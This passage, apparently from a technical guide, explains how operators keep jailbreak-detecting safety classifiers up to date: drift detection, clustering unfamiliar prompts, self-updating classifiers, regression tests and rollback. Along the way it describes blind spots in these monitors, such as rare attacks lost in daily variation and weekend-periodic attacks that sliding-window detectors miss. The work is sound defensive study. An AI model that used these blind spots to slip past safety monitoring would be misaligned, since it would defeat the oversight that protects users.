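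Rare attacks are also hard to detect by counting. Suppose 20,000 of a million daily messages normally fall in the uncertain region. That number will vary by about 140 from day to day by chance. If 100 new attacks all land in the region, the increase will be hard to distinguish from this normal variation.

Looking for groups of similar, unfamiliar messages is more promising. Ming and colleagues turn each conversation *x* into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate

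*s*(*x*) = average of [1 − cos(*x*, *x*′)] over the ten nearest training examples *x*′

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so a high score means the classifier hasn't trained on anything similar. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, groups them by similarity, and shows a group to a person once it has at least 30 members. Grouping is necessary because even traffic exactly like the training data would produce about 10,000 high scores per million conversations. But a dangerous method that only a few people use may never produce a group of 30.

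Some systems update without a person's involvement. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that flags unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. In simulations with ten types of jailbreak, it reached its best performance after a median of two updates, each using one prompt. It recognised unfamiliar jailbreaks with 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision, but more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. With that mix, the figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%, or 35,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. The researchers updated the classifier only on actual jailbreaks, so they didn't test what happens when it learns from its false alarms.

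Drift detectors can also miss large changes because many of them compare two windows of data, such as last week and this week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that common versions of this method cannot detect some real changes, however much data they have. For example, if attackers were already active every weekend when monitoring began, each week-long window contains one weekend of attacks. Any two adjacent windows then look the same, even though traffic changes greatly between Friday and Saturday.

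In their experiments, a detector with two sliding windows missed a repeating pattern of this kind, but one that compared recent data with all earlier data found it easily. The second detector missed changes confined to its starting period, and the sliding windows caught some of those. Using several detectors with different windows therefore leaves fewer changes undetected.

In a water network, Hinder and colleagues found that one-day windows mainly detected weekends, when people use water differently, while one-week windows were not affected by this pattern and mainly detected a leak. An operator could use one-week windows to avoid false alarms on weekends, but would then need another check for attacks that occur on weekends.

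Drift detectors are also hard to evaluate. Komorniczak (2026) explains in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* that nobody knows the true dates of change in real data, so researchers often judge a detector by the accuracy of the classifier it controls. This rewards detectors that raise constant false alarms, since each alarm triggers retraining. In one study that Komorniczak cites, rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals gave better results than any of the drift detectors tested. However, rebuilding too often can make a classifier forget useful patterns. An operator should probably retrain on a regular schedule and treat a drift alarm as a reason to investigate.

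### An update routine

For each exchange, the operator should log the score, the action taken, and the versions of the classifier, threshold and policy in use. The operator should also record where each label came from, such as a reviewer, a red team, a random audit or the classifier itself, and which generator and which attack or rule produced each synthetic example. If a source turns out to be bad, the operator can then remove every label and example that came from it.

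After an update, the operator can also run the classifier on older logged traffic to find earlier uses of the newly added attack. This may reveal how long attackers have been using it and what else they tried. If the operator keeps logs for only 30 days, the search should happen soon after the update, because the relevant logs may be deleted before the next quarterly review.

Random audits of unflagged traffic rarely find rare attacks, as the fraud research showed, so reviewers should spend most of their time on unfamiliar groups of messages and on messages that score just below the threshold. They should still check a small random sample, which can turn up problems that nobody thought to look for. Random checks work much better for finding wrong labels. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen variants and finds no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are mislabelled.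 Reading even 20 self-labelled attacks would expose a training set in which ten out of eleven are false alarms.

What to regenerate depends on what changed:

| What changed | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers use a new disguise for a familiar harm | Generate harmful and harmless requests in that disguise |
| A new kind of harm appears | Write a rule for it, then generate attacks and close harmless lookalikes |
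| The classifier flags a new harmless topic | Add harmless examples on that topic, and keep some attacks on it |
| The operator rewrites its policy | Relabel old examples and regenerate those the new rule affects |
| Only the share of attacks changes | Correct the probabilities or move the threshold, without generating data |

Each update can undo earlier ones. Yang and colleagues updated their classifier in two ways and tested each version on ordinary prompts. The F1 score was 85% when they changed only a small set of added parameters and 80% when they changed all the parameters. Two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score about 80%. Because the updates contained only attacks, changing all the parameters may have taught the classifier to flag everything.

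The operator needs a permanent set of regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The set should contain real attacks from every known family, including methods that attackers seem to have abandoned, because they can return. It should also include harmless messages that earlier versions wrongly flagged, particularly from people whose work involves the same subject. A real attack that was used to generate synthetic variants can stay in the set to confirm that the classifier now catches it, but it shouldn't be used to measure recall.

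Both versions of the classifier should be evaluated on the same test examples, because the attacks on which they differ are more informative than each version's average score. Suppose the new version misses nine attacks that the old version caught, and catches one that the old version missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new version would happen only about 1% of the time.

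Before releasing an update, the operator should run it in shadow mode on live traffic and decide what would trigger a rollback. Reasonable triggers include a flag rate above the agreed limit, a clear drop in recall on any serious attack family, or a jump in false alarms for one profession. The operator must keep the old classifier and its threshold ready to use, because the same score can mean something different in each version.

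Rolling back also restores the weakness that the update was meant to fix. For a severe threat, the operator can run both versions for a while and block whatever either one flags. If each flags 0.05% of traffic, together they flag at most 0.1%. A filter that looks for the new attack's typical wording takes fewer resources and can serve as a stopgap. Peng and colleagues found that such filters worked well against attacks similar to those already seen, but noticeably less well against new variants.

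If bad training data caused the failure, the operator also has to remove those data before the next scheduled retraining, or the failure will recur.
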